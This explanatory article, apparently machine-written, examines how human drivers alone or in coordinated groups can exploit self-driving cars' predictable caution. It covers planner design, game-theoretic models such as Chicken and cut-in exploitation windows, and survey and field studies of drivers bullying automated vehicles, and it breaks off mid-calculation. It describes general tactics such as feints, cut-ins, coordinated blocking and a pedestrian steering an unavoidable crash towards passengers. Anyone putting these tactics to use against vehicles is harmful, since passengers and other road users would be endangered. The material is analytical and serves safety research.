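# How human drivers, alone or in coordinated groups, can manipulate self-driving cars

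## How does a self-driving car decide what to do around other drivers?

In a self-driving car, software uses sensor data to control steering, braking and acceleration. By watching how such cars behave, other drivers may learn over time how large a gap they keep, when they give way, and which movements they treat as the start of a lane change. A driver can then manipulate a self-driving car by moving or signaling to provoke a reaction that benefits the driver or harms someone else. Drivers can do this alone or together.

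Self-driving cars are now a regular part of traffic in some cities. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, reports in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its cars have driven more than 200 million miles with no human driving. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists six metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida where its robotaxis run unsupervised.

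### One decision, from sensing to braking

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a motorway. A car slightly ahead in the next lane starts to drift towards the lane line because its driver is about to cut in.

A self-driving car first senses its surroundings. On a Waymo car, cameras pick up colours and signs, lidar measures shape and distance with laser light, and radar measures speed. Tesla relies on cameras alone. Software then converts the raw readings, traditionally into a list of objects. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) uses a typical research setup, in which a detector draws a box around each vehicle and estimates its position, heading, size and velocity. A tracker links the boxes from one moment to the next and drops a vehicle that the detector has missed for a full second.

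The software next forecasts where nearby road users will be over the next few seconds, a step called trajectory prediction. The drifting car might stay in its lane or move across. Its sideways drift, its turn signal and the room available all affect which is more likely. The sensors cannot measure what the other driver intends, so the software has to infer it from movement and signals. This is why a feint can work, where a driver moves or signals in a way that suggests a manoeuvre they do not intend to make.

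The planner takes over from there. This is the software that chooses the car's manoeuvre and path from what it perceives and predicts. It might hold its speed, ease off, brake or change lanes, and it needs some way of ranking these. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, use a common form of score, computed at each time step $t$:

$$u_t = \lambda_R\, r_t - \sum_m \lambda_m\, c_t^{(m)}$$

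Here $r_t$ is the progress the car makes, each $c_t^{(m)}$ is a safety penalty for an event such as a collision or leaving the road, and the $\lambda$ terms are weights that set how much progress the car gives up for a given reduction in danger. If another driver looks likely to cut in, a planner with heavy safety weights slows down early, because it loses only a little progress and avoids a large possible penalty.

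The last step, control, converts the chosen path into brake pressure and steering angle. The cycle then repeats with fresh sensor data, and a new plan replaces the old one.

### Time to collision

Engineers need a measure of how urgent a situation like this is. A common one is time to collision, the seconds until two road users would hit each other if both kept their present speed and course. For one car following another in the same lane,

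$$\text{TTC} = \frac{s}{\Delta v}$$

where $s$ is the gap from bumper to bumper and $\Delta v$ is the follower's speed minus the leader's. If the follower drives at 25 m/s, the leader at 20 m/s and the gap is 20 m, the time to collision is 20 / 5 = 4 seconds. If both drive at the same speed, $\Delta v$ is zero and the time to collision is infinite, however small the gap. The measure therefore leaves out an obvious danger, which is that the car in front may brake.

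### A textbook rule for following another car

A rule for following has to cover that danger too. The best-known example is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used in 2000 to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It gives a car's acceleration from its own speed, the gap ahead and the rate at which the gap is closing:

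$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

- $v$ is the car's speed and $v_0$ the speed it would drive on an empty road.
- $a$ is its maximum acceleration and $b$ a comfortable rate of braking.
- $s$ is the actual gap and $s^*$ the desired gap.
- $s_0$ is the minimum gap, the one the car keeps in standing traffic.
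- $T$ is the headway, the time the car should take to cover the rest of the desired gap at its present speed.

The fourth-power term reduces acceleration as the car nears its desired speed. The squared braking term grows quickly once the actual gap falls below the desired one. The last part of $s^*$ increases the desired gap when the car is closing in on the car ahead.

Now put the cut-in into the formula. The self-driving car drives at 25 m/s, with a desired speed of 30 m/s, a headway of 1.5 s, a minimum gap of 2 m and a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s². The other car slips in 20 m ahead at exactly the same speed, so $\Delta v$ is zero and the desired gap is 2 + 25 × 1.5 = 39.5 m. Then

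$$\dot v = 1-\left(\frac{25}{30}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{39.5}{20}\right)^{2} = 1-0.48-3.90 \approx -3.4\ \text{m/s}^2$$

That is firm braking, about twice the comfortable rate of 1.67 m/s² in a standard set of values for the model. The time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing. The rule makes the car brake only because the gap is too short to be safe if the newcomer slows.

With comfortable braking set at 1.67 m/s², the self-driving car slows by about 2 m/s over two and a half seconds under the formula, then falls back gradually. If the other driver holds 25 m/s, the gap eventually settles at about 55 m. The other driver gains a place in the lane, and the self-driving car ends up 35 m further back than it would have been, a delay of 1.4 seconds.

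If the newcomer is 2 m/s slower than the self-driving car, the formula gives much harder braking of about 8.1 m/s², close to an emergency stop. Yet the time to collision is 10 seconds, and braking at 0.1 m/s² would be enough to avoid contact if the newcomer kept its speed. *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (2009) treats the model as a good basis for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, but points out that a cut-in shrinks the gap suddenly, which does not happen in the one-lane model. It adds a rule that softens the reaction to cut-ins while keeping the model essentially free of crashes. The 3.4 m/s² is therefore only what one textbook formula gives, and a commercial car in the same spot may well brake more gently.

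### Hand-written and learned planners

The Intelligent Driver Model is a simple hand-written planner. People choose the formula and its numbers, and anyone with the code can work out what the car will do. Sadeghi and colleagues used it as a lane-following planner in CARLA, a driving simulator. A learned planner is a neural network trained on examples, usually recordings of human driving, and often also by trial and error in simulation.

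The industry has moved from writing driving rules by hand to having neural networks learn them. In a talk quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla's AI chief Ashok Elluswamy said the company used to prefer explicit modules because they were easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values was really difficult". Tesla replaced the old code with an end-to-end network, which takes in camera images and outputs driving commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Wayve and Waabi are also building end-to-end networks.

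Waymo also drives with a learned model, but one with more separate parts. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that combines the sensor data into objects, a slower one that interprets unusual scenes, and a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path. A slide in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) still shows predictions of other road users and driving actions as separate outputs. Training passes errors back through all the components at once, so, as Understanding AI points out, Waymo's system is also end-to-end in that sense.

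Waymo adds a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and steps in if the path risks a collision. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo is a market leader judging its rivals' method, and the rivals disagree. For someone trying to exploit the car, the layer matters because it sets firmer limits on what a learned planner may do.

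Self-driving cars also differ in whether a person supervises them. Tesla's customer software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), requires a driver who watches the road, and so did Tesla's robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area as of mid-2026. If an attacker provokes one of these cars, the driver may take over partway through.

An outsider can still largely predict a car that nobody programmed rule by rule, because the network's internal numbers normally stay fixed between training and the next software update. The same inputs then produce the same action or, where the software samples among several plausible moves, the same probability of each move. Sadeghi and colleagues write this as $a_t = \pi(f(s_t))$, where the perception system $f$ turns the state of the road $s_t$ into a perceived state, and a fixed policy $\pi$ turns that into an action $a_t$. Their study excludes end-to-end systems,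 but a network with fixed numbers fits the same description if one treats it as a single function.

Training also tends to make a car's behaviour predictable. Human drivers nearly always brake for a car that is halfway into their lane, and simulated training penalises collisions, so a network that learns from both will brake too. Every car on the same release runs the same software, so a driver who has worked out how one of them reacts has learned something about thousands of others, which is not true of human drivers.

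This knowledge is less exact than a formula, though. No two cut-ins are identical, and an outsider learns a tendency with exceptions. A software update can also make that knowledge out of date overnight. Tesla began sending out version 15 of its software on 21 November 2026. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) quotes release notes that describe an upgrade to "every part of the end-to-end driving network". *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* (Nedelea) reports that one early tester found the new version more cautious around pedestrians than version 14. The tester's impression came from a single drive of about 25 minutes, but a change of this kind would upset an attacker's expectations.

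Planners that learn from recordings of normal traffic have a weakness that hand-written planners need not share, because those recordings contain few aggressive cut-ins and almost no coordinated blocking. Nie and colleagues argue that research planners trained mainly on such recordings remain brittle in those situations. Waymo and Tesla are aware of the gap. Waymo rehearses events such as a car cutting across three freeway lanes in closed-loop simulation, where the self-driving car's actions change what happens next. Tesla says a 2026 software release for its older cars handles cut-ins better.

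### What an attacker can do, and why

Manipulation by driving is a narrow part of self-driving car security. The attacker controls the speed, position, braking and indicators of one or more cars, but does not hack the software, alter road signs, blind the sensors or send false radio messages. An attacker car is one whose driver, human or simulated, drives so as to make the self-driving car fail. The attacker car is physically present, and the sensors show its true position.

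Sadeghi and colleagues tampered directly with the scene as the software perceived it, deleting a vehicle for a moment or shifting its position. They searched for errors that looked minor by standard measures of perception quality but still led the planner to break a driving rule, and found them for both planners they tested. A driver on the road cannot alter the perceived scene this way, but can behave in a way that the software perceives correctly and then misjudges or answers with more caution than the situation needs. The driver does not need the source code to do this, because watching the car react, many times if necessary, may be enough.

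People could have different reasons for manipulating a self-driving car. The most ordinary is to save time. A driver takes a gap or goes first at a junction because the self-driving car will probably give way, which is known as bullying. This driver wants the car's safety systems to work perfectly, since a collision would be far worse than losing a few seconds. Someone making mischief wants to make the car stop suddenly or hesitate, perhaps for an audience. An attacker who wants to cause delay needs the car to stay stuck for minutes. That attacker might be a protester or someone trying to hold up a particular passenger.

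Causing a crash is harder, because the car drives cautiously. The attacker has to create a situation in which the car brakes too late or swerves into something else, and several cars working together can block escape routes that one car would leave open. Fraud is harder still in one respect, because a driver who stages a collision to claim compensation must also make it look like the self-driving car's fault.

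Any of these people could cut in 20 m ahead of a self-driving car. The driver in a hurry only needs the car to brake, but the fraudster wants a collision and fails if the car brakes in time.

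## Why does predictable caution invite exploitation?

A driver who cuts in 20 m ahead of a self-driving car takes a serious risk only if the car might fail to brake. The surer the driver is that it will brake, the more tempting it is to cut in. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, models this situation as a game called Chicken.

### Chicken on a narrow road

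Suppose a human driver and a self-driving car approach each other on a road too narrow for both, and each can go or yield. If one goes and the other yields, the one that goes gets 1, for the time saved, and the one that yields gets −1. If both yield, each gets 0. If both go, they crash and each gets −100. These numbers are illustrative. Each cell below lists the human driver's payoff first.

| | Car yields | Car goes |
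|---|---|---|
| **Driver yields** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Driver goes** | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

The driver's best response is the action with the highest payoff given what the car does. If the car goes, the driver should yield, because yielding gives −1 and going gives −100. Going is better if the car yields, because it gives 1 instead of 0, so the driver's best response to a car that always yields is always to go.

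*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes the same problem on a one-lane bridge. The car closer to the bridge has the right of way, but a human driver who is farther away can keep going anyway, forcing a self-driving car with hard-coded caution to back off.

Even without a rule that it must always yield, the car will give way if its planner weighs progress against danger and the human commits first. Once the human's car is on the narrow stretch, the planner can only choose between losing 1 and losing 100, so it yields. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits and a follower responds. Most human drivers would give way at that point too, but the leader can't count on it, because a human might be drunk, distracted or too angry to stop.

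A self-driving car is exploitable because it predictably yields, not because it is predictable. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) explains that in a game of chicken, a player who convincingly commits to never swerving beats any rational opponent, so a car that predictably went ahead would win. A cautious car also can't opt out of the game, because refusing to play amounts to yielding.

### The 1% threshold

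Now suppose the car holds its ground with probability $p$ and yields the rest of the time. The driver's expected payoffs are

$$\text{going: } (1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-100) = 1-101p$$

$$\text{yielding: } (1-p)\cdot 0 + p\cdot(-1) = -p$$

Going pays more only while $1-101p > -p$, which means $p < 1/100$. A rational driver stops going once $p$ exceeds 1%.

If a driver gains $G$ by going when the other car yields, loses $L$ by yielding when it goes, and loses $C$ in a crash, the threshold for $p$, the probability that the other car goes, is $G/(G+C-L)$. A driver in such a hurry that $G$ is 5 will keep going until $p$ reaches 4.8%, while one who puts the loss from a crash at 10,000 will stop at 0.01%.

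A self-driving car that refuses to yield one time in a hundred deters drivers only by creating a real risk of a crash. Suppose a fleet faces a million contests over right of way a year, and in 1% of them the human driver goes anyway, having misjudged the odds or not noticed the car. If the fleet's cars refused to yield in 1% of those 10,000 contests, their makers' programming would cause 100 crashes a year.

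Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, find the same problem with pedestrians. In their model, a vehicle that always yields can fail to make any progress, and a small chance of a real collision prevents this. They call deliberately causing crashes unethical and warn that the law might treat a programmed collision as premeditated.

In a 2018 consultation summary, the Scottish Law Commission asks whether a car should ever drive towards a pedestrian who may be hurt if they don't move. A human driver with right of way might edge forward through a crowd, but not if the crowd has gathered around a casualty, and software may struggle to tell the difference. The Commission also cites a United Nations resolution under which automated driving systems should try to "safely tolerate errors" by other road users. A car that refused to give way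 in order to discourage bad behaviour would fit badly with that resolution.

Drivers would also have to know about the threat. A driver who never yields would need about 69 contests for an even chance of meeting a car that refuses to yield, and would then learn of the policy through a crash. The manufacturer would therefore have to announce the policy, and drivers would have to believe it. A bluff, in which the car rolls forward but always brakes in the end, stops working once enough people have seen it brake.

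An experiment with a real vehicle shows how much belief matters. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) asked 27 people to cross in front of a small self-driving vehicle 20 times each. When a collision looked possible, the vehicle's controller chose between full and half speed, with probabilities taken from a version of Chicken played over many short turns. For safety, the vehicle moved at only 0.2 m/s, and a person on board could cut the motors.

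That person made three emergency stops. All the pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one. Across the experiment, the model fitted best when the penalty to a pedestrian for a "crash" was only 3 seconds. The low speed and the operator probably explain much of why the figure is so low, and the model's "crash" also includes coming uncomfortably close. Still, if people took the threat of a crash this lightly in the narrow-road game, the penalty would be 3 instead of 100. The threshold would then rise from 1% to 33%, so the threat would have to be carried out far more often.

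These difficulties have led researchers to look for penalties that hurt nobody, such as making a bully wait.

### Pedestrians, cyclists and cut-ins

The best-known version of the argument concerns pedestrians. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of his journal article, Millard-Ball (2016) observes that people on foot usually let cars go first, even where they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver might be drunk or not looking. But pedestrians know that a self-driving car will be attentive and obey the law, so they can make it slow down just by stepping into the street.

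UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* reports that in Millard-Ball's model, pedestrians yield to human drivers but cross in front of self-driving cars. He therefore expects self-driving cars to be slow in dense city centres, with some trips shifting to walking and cycling. In a passage quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, he compares riding in one to driving along a street full of unsupervised small children. He adds that self-driving cars might exploit one another in the same way, each cutting in because the other will brake.

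Millard-Ball was imagining the streets of 2050 rather than reporting tests of real cars, and his argument holds only if the car has room to stop and people recognise it as self-driving. Yvkoff (2016), in *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, notes that Volvo planned to leave its pilot cars unmarked. Recognition seems to matter to drivers too. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) cites research in which human drivers responded differently to automated vehicles only when they could identify them by sight.

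*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) models a similar case with a cyclist at a zebra crossing. The cyclist can wait, dismount and walk, or ride across, although the rules give priority only to someone on foot. The approaching vehicle can go or stop, and the cyclist can tell whether a human is driving it. When the vehicle stops, the cyclist's payoff is 20 for riding across and 15 for walking. The payoff for being hit while riding is −500.

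Stopping is a strictly dominant strategy for the self-driving car, meaning that it is better for the car than going, whatever the cyclist does. The cyclist therefore always rides. With a human driver, there are two stable outcomes. Either the cyclist waits and the driver goes, or the cyclist rides and the driver stops. There is also a mixed outcome, in which the driver goes with probability 7/261, or 2.7%. At that probability, waiting and riding are equally good for the cyclist, as they were at 1% on the narrow road.

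The result depends heavily on how Michieli and Badia scored the car. In ordinary Chicken, yielding isn't dominant, because going scores higher when the other player yields. Their self-driving car scores higher for stopping (10) than for driving on, even when the cyclist is waiting too. The model therefore shows what follows if a car always prefers to stop, but not whether real cars do. Michieli and Badia call the assumption that the cars always yield simplistic. A current planner that also rewards progress would drive on past a cyclist who was clearly waiting.

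They then add a fine of 15 that is always imposed for crossing out of turn, after which the cyclist waits and the car goes. The result changes because the new version also raises the payoff for waiting to at least 15. The fine alone would cut the payoff for riding from 20 to 5, which is still more than the 3 the cyclist originally got when both stopped.

Braking distance also limits this boldness. In a second model, a pedestrian needs about 2.7 seconds to cross a lane and a self-driving car brakes at 2.5 m/s². At 30 km/h the car stops in about 14 m, so a pedestrian 20 m ahead can safely step out. At 50 km/h it needs 39 m to stop and would reach the pedestrian in 1.7 seconds despite braking, so the pedestrian stays on the pavement. In the simulations, people crossed more often in front of self-driving cars than in front of human drivers, but the self-driving cars averaged 30 km/h and the human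 drivers 50 km/h, so speed explains part of the difference.

*The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (Song, 2026) models a cut-in as a Stackelberg game with the human driver as the leader. The driver knows that a self-driving car will brake to restore its safe gap, but expects another human to hold speed. The driver therefore cuts into some gaps in front of a self-driving car that they would leave alone in front of a human. Song calls this range of gaps the exploitation window.

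Suppose, for illustration, that the smallest acceptable gap is 15 m in front of a self-driving car and 25 m in front of a human. The 20 m cut-in falls inside the window. Song assumes that gaps follow an exponential distribution, so the share of gaps inside the window is

$$e^{-15\lambda}-e^{-25\lambda}, \qquad \lambda=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho L}$$

where $\rho$ is the number of vehicles per metre of lane and $L$ is the length each one occupies. With 20 vehicles per kilometre and 5 m per vehicle, $\lambda$ is 0.022 and the share is about 14%, or one gap in seven.

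Exploitation requires a human driver to cut in and a self-driving car to brake, so it is rare when either kind of vehicle is scarce. In Song's simulations, traffic suffers most when about 45% of vehicles are automated, and the repeated braking sets off jams that have no other visible cause. But the model assumes that self-driving cars yield and that drivers know it, so it gives a reason to expect more cut-ins without measuring how many occur on real roads.

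### Learning the rule and sharing it

An article in Scientific American on Millard-Ball's paper predicted that pedestrians would quickly work out how self-driving cars behave and adapt. *Information, uncertainty and the manipulability of artificial intelligence autonomous vehicles systems* (Osório and Pinto, 2019) similarly argues that even if a company keeps its decision process private, people can reconstruct much of it from past decisions.

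How long this takes depends on how sure someone wants to be. After $n$ contests in which the car always yielded, an observer can be 95% confident that it refuses to yield in less than about $3/n$ of contests. Getting that figure below the 1% threshold takes about 300 contests. A commuter who had one such contest a day would need most of a year, by which time a software update might have changed the car's behaviour.

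The fleet shortens that wait. Because all cars on a release share their software, 300 people can each try once and compare notes.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) uses the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on one model, which turns otherwise isolated errors into systemic ones. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single unusual input can make agents built on language models all fail at once. Neither paper is about cars, but the same mechanism applies to them. If a driver can make one self-driving car brake too hard by drifting towards the lane line in a particular way, the same move will probably work on the next car from that fleet.

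A weakness in shared software can affect many cars at once. *Collective behavior and emergent risks* (2017) reports that Fiat Chrysler issued a patch for 1.4 million cars after researchers demonstrated weaknesses in vehicle software. Those were older, conventional cars, and attackers had to break into the software, but a driver can exploit a self-driving car's caution just by cutting in. Shared software also lets one update fix every car. An operator that collects data from its whole fleet may spot a trick after a few dozen attempts, whereas human drivers would each have to learn about it separately.

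Attackers on the road also have a harder job than hackers. Osório and Pinto cite the argument that hackers can probe a program repeatedly with little effort, while a physical attack takes effort each time and the target may adapt. Manipulating a self-driving car falls somewhere in between. An attacker can easily test whether the car yields at a junction, but testing how it behaves just before a crash could kill the attacker.

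### Steering a crash that cannot be avoided

Some writers worry that people could also use a known rule to hurt someone. Suppose a self-driving car must choose the least harmful option when it can't avoid a crash. In Osório and Pinto's example, a young man deliberately steps in front of such a car, which is carrying an elderly passenger and can't stop in time. Under its rule, hitting the young man is the greater harm, so the car swerves off the road and puts the passenger at risk. If the young man knows the rule, he can use the car to hurt the passenger without endangering himself.

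Their remedy is uncertainty. Let $D_{\text{in}}$ be the expected damage to the passengers if the car protects the pedestrian, and $D_{\text{out}}$ the expected damage to the pedestrian if it protects the passengers. Without uncertainty, the car protects the pedestrian whenever $D_{\text{in}} < D_{\text{out}}$. Now suppose that it protects the passengers with probability $\mu$ instead, and that the attacker values harm to them as much as his own safety. He has no reason to step out once

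$$\mu \ge \frac{D_{\text{in}}}{D_{\text{in}}+D_{\text{out}}}$$

In the numerical example, $D_{\text{in}}$ is 0.25 and $D_{\text{out}}$ is 0.5, so $\mu$ must be at least 1/3. A moderate amount of noise in the decision gives a $\mu$ of only 0.309, but doubling the noise raises it to 0.401, which is enough.

However, at 0.401 the car picks the more harmful option in 40% of such emergencies, which raises expected damage from 0.25 to 0.35. Nearly all the pedestrians harmed as a result would be innocent, since few people step in front of cars to hurt the passengers. A car that always protected its passengers would also remove the incentive, but it would do more harm than necessary in some genuine accidents.

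All of this assumes that cars have such a rule, which companies have denied. The 2018 consultation asked whether developers should have to publish their ethics policies, including any value they place on human lives. According to the Scottish Law Commission's analysis, 71 of 115 respondents said yes, but many questioned whether cars had or should have such policies. Wayve, a developer of self-driving software, said it could not put a value on human life. The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research said that they would oppose any system that valued some lives above others, and that cars should stay out of situations where a crash is unavoidable.

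These answers predate today's robotaxi fleets and don't quite settle the matter. A learned planner can have a regular tendency that nobody wrote down. If it reliably swerves for a person in the road, an attacker could exploit that even without a table of human values. But he would have to appear too late for braking to work, predict which way the car would swerve, and risk his life on that prediction. The consultation also raised the option of a car that brakes and never swerves onto the pavement. Stepping out in front of such a car could still jolt its passengers or cause a rear-end collision, but it couldn't send the car into people on the pavement.

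Attacks that pick victims by age or number depend on rules that developers say they don't use. Ordinary manipulation requires only that a self-driving car tries to avoid collisions. Osório and Pinto quote the philosopher Patrick Lin's warning that drivers may cut in front of a self-driving car because they know it will slow down or swerve.

### How predictability prevents crashes

A less predictable car would be harder for aggressive drivers to exploit, but it would also endanger everyone who relies on that predictability. A driver behind the car expects it not to brake at random, and a child on a zebra crossing needs it to stop every time.

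In the game of chicken, suppose both players on the narrow road go 1% of the time, which leaves each indifferent between going and yielding. They crash once in 10,000 meetings, and each has an expected payoff of −0.01. If the self-driving car always yields and the human driver knows it, the driver can always go and they never crash. The driver gets 1 and the car gets −1. Predictable yielding therefore raises their combined payoff slightly, from −0.02 to 0, but it is unfair to the people in the self-driving car.

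In Michieli and Badia's cyclist model, the predictability of self-driving cars also reduces collisions. With a human driver in the mixed outcome, the cyclist rides 6.3% of the time and the driver goes 2.7% of the time, so about 0.17% of encounters end in a collision. With a self-driving car none do, because each side knows what the other will do. Simulated collisions fell as the share of self-driving cars rose, even though cyclists became bolder. The drop in collisions, like the boldness, follows from the assumption that self-driving cars always stop, so it is weak evidence about real roads. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* also reports research in which automated vehicles influenced nearby human drivers, which steadied traffic and lowered crash risk.

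A self-driving car can also be predictable without giving way every time. On the one-lane bridge, it could cross when it arrived first and wait when it arrived second, and other drivers could rely on that. It would still have to brake for a driver who broke the rule, so drivers could still bully it, but they would have fewer chances.

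## Do people take advantage of self-driving cars?

Game theory predicts that drivers will push in front of a car they expect to yield. Stories of drivers who cut off robotaxis can't test this prediction, because some drivers cut off everybody. Liu (2022), in *Social interactions between human and machine drivers*, a talk about a series of driver surveys, likewise says that some people will always drive aggressively to get ahead, and that self-driving cars will meet some of them. A proper test compares how people treat a self-driving car with how they treat a human driver in the same position.

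Liu describes two competing hypotheses about how people treat self-driving cars. Under the etiquette equality hypothesis, people automatically treat machines with the same manners they use with each other, as 1990s research on computers proposed. Under the etiquette inequality hypothesis, people stay aware that the other driver is a machine and treat it differently. The evidence so far supports each hypothesis in some situations.

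### What drivers say they would do

The best-known remark about bullying self-driving cars comes from a British participant in a focus group, who said, "They're going to stop and you're just going to nip round." It appears in *Autonomous Vehicles* (Tennant, Howard and colleagues, 2016), a London School of Economics study made with the tyre company Goodyear. The study included six focus groups of eight people each and an online survey of 11,827 people in 11 European countries.

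Another British participant expected to be "overwhelmed by niceness", and some people thought human drivers might become more considerate in return. The study gives no percentage for either view. Stern's *Top 12 Ways People Could Prank a Fully Driverless Vehicle* attributes the bullying idea to the online survey of thousands of drivers, but it came from an in-person discussion among a handful of people.

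The survey bears on bullying only indirectly. A quarter of respondents said they sometimes, usually or always force their way in when two queues of traffic merge. Of these, 64% were in the half of the sample that was more open to self-driving cars, which implies that about 45% of the other respondents were. Tennant and colleagues suggest that combative drivers may see self-driving cars as easier to deal with than humans. That is a guess, and there are other possible explanations. Young drivers, for example, may be both pushier and keener on new technology.

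Opinions in 2016 also changed easily. The share of respondents who felt uncomfortable about driving alongside self-driving cars fell from 41% at the start of the questionnaire to 32% at the end, about 20 minutes later. Few people had sat in a self-driving car, and many had never seen one on the road. *Public discomfort at the prospect of autonomous vehicles* (2019), by three members of the team, says that people make sense of a new technology through experience they already have. In 2016 that was experience of human drivers, but people in San Francisco or Phoenix can now draw on encounters with robotaxis.

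In *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) asked 998 drivers (495 in China and 503 in South Korea) directly about bullying, using eleven imagined traffic situations. In one, the participant is driving in the middle of three lanes and comes up behind a slow car. The participant then rates, from 1 to 10, how likely they are to overtake on the right, which is considered rude.

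Some participants read that the other car had a human driver, and the rest read that it was automated. Someone who saw both versions might give matching answers to look fair, or different answers because the researchers seem to expect a difference. Overall, participants reported stronger intentions to bully automated cars than human drivers. Men and younger people reported more aggressive intentions than women and older people, and Chinese participants more than Korean ones.

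The questionnaire covers more than taking the right of way. Liu defines bullying as any improper or violent behaviour meant to cause damage or get in another vehicle's way. Overtaking a slow car on the right, for example, doesn't depend on that car yielding. A higher total score could therefore mean that people expect to get away with more, or that they feel less need to be polite. The scores also measure only what people say they would do.

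### Exploitation without hostility

In the survey by Liu and colleagues, people's attitudes toward self-driving cars were only weakly linked to their intention to bully them. Across China and South Korea together, the correlation between a favourable attitude and the intention to bully was −0.087. Squaring that figure shows that attitude accounted for less than 1% of the variation in intention. In China alone the correlation was −0.165, or just under 3% of the variation, and in South Korea there was no significant link.

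This fits the European finding that people who push into queues were, if anything, more open to self-driving cars. A driver who takes a robotaxi's turn at a junction may have nothing against robotaxis. Publicity campaigns may therefore not stop this behavior, because people who came to like the technology would still save just as much time by pushing in.

Moral judgement may matter more than attitude. Liu, Zhai and Li (2022), in *Is it OK to bully automated cars?*, showed 956 people a video, filmed from the car behind, of a car that brakes suddenly and keeps braking. The researchers told some viewers that the car behind was automated and others that a person was driving it. When asked about the braking driver's behaviour towards "the automated car" or "the human driver", viewers judged the behaviour towards the automated car more acceptable, less risky and less immoral. They also felt less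 anger and disgust.

The difference disappeared when the questions mentioned only the braking driver's behaviour, even though viewers had received the same information about the car behind. So viewers were more lenient only when the question drew their attention to the victim. Drivers on the road get no such prompt, but they may be able to see that a car is automated. A Waymo car has conspicuous sensors, while a Tesla under software control looks much like one driven by a person. The lane-change research mentioned earlier likewise found that drivers reacted differently only to automated vehicles they could recognise.

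Frustration is another motive, and it is easy to confuse with exploitation. Liu describes a survey of 622 people who reported more anger when an automated car did something annoying than when a human driver did the same thing. In 2021, Lee and colleagues similarly found that participants judged a self-driving car's actions to be unintentional but still chose to react more aggressively to it than to a human driver. An annoyed driver who swings around a hesitant robotaxi may cut it off as badly as someone who planned to exploit its caution, but the remedies differ. If the robotaxi drove more smoothly, it would calm the annoyed driver but do little to deter someone who set out to exploit it.

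Early crash records may show some of this frustration. Liu cites a 2020 analysis in which more than 60% of crashes involving automated vehicles were rear-end collisions, compared with 14% for conventional cars, though the 14% covers only cars hit from behind and the first figure covers rear-end collisions in general. Many of the sideswipes seemed to happen when drivers stuck behind a slow or stopped automated car misjudged an attempt to pass it. These crashes involved test cars from the 2010s, which drove more hesitantly than current robotaxis.

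### Surveys that found little or no difference

Li and Liu, however, found in two experiments that people reported much the same intentions towards automated and conventional cars. Participants considered nine ordinary traffic situations, such as following another car. One experiment asked how likely they were to be courteous, for instance by keeping a comfortable distance, and the other asked how likely they were to be discourteous, for instance by following closely.

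Liu, who co-authored both that study and the bullying surveys, offers several explanations. People may treat a self-driving car more harshly than other cars only when it does something irritating. Or participants may have been thinking about the traffic and not noticed the label "automated". If the label is that easy to overlook in a questionnaire, small differences in wording could determine whether a survey finds an effect.

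A 2019 study by Wong also found almost no difference in how drivers negotiated with automated and manually driven vehicles, except that people facing an automated vehicle were more likely to keep going because they thought they had the right of way. A driver who has priority is entitled to use it, so this isn't bullying. But it suggests that drivers may not show automated vehicles some of the small courtesies they show each other, such as waving another driver through.

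Averages may also hide differences between drivers. In a video-based study, Ma and Zhang grouped participants by driving style and found that only those with an aggressive or moderate style intended to drive more aggressively towards automated vehicles than towards human drivers. If that holds on the road, a study of careful drivers would miss the effect, even though a robotaxi in rush-hour traffic would regularly encounter drivers who take advantage of it.

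### What drivers do when the car is really there

Stating an intention in a survey carries no risk of a collision, so Soni, Reddy and colleagues ran a field experiment in 2022, which Liu summarises. They used a "Wizard of Oz" car, which appears to drive itself but has a person secretly in control. This lets researchers study how people react to automation without having to trust a real automated system near the public.

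The main measure was the critical gap, roughly the shortest gap in front of an approaching car that a driver will accept. Drivers accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of the apparently automated car than in front of a human-driven one. They also left less space after overtaking it. Both results come from real driving and match what the theory of exploitation predicts.

They also support Song's assumption that cut-ins have an exploitation window. How much this matters depends on the size of the difference. In the earlier example, with smallest acceptable gaps of 15 m for a self-driving car and 25 m for a human, about 14% of gaps fell inside the window. If the gap for a self-driving car were 23 m instead, the share would be

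$$e^{-23\lambda}-e^{-25\lambda} \approx 0.603-0.577 = 0.026, \qquad \lambda = 0.022$$

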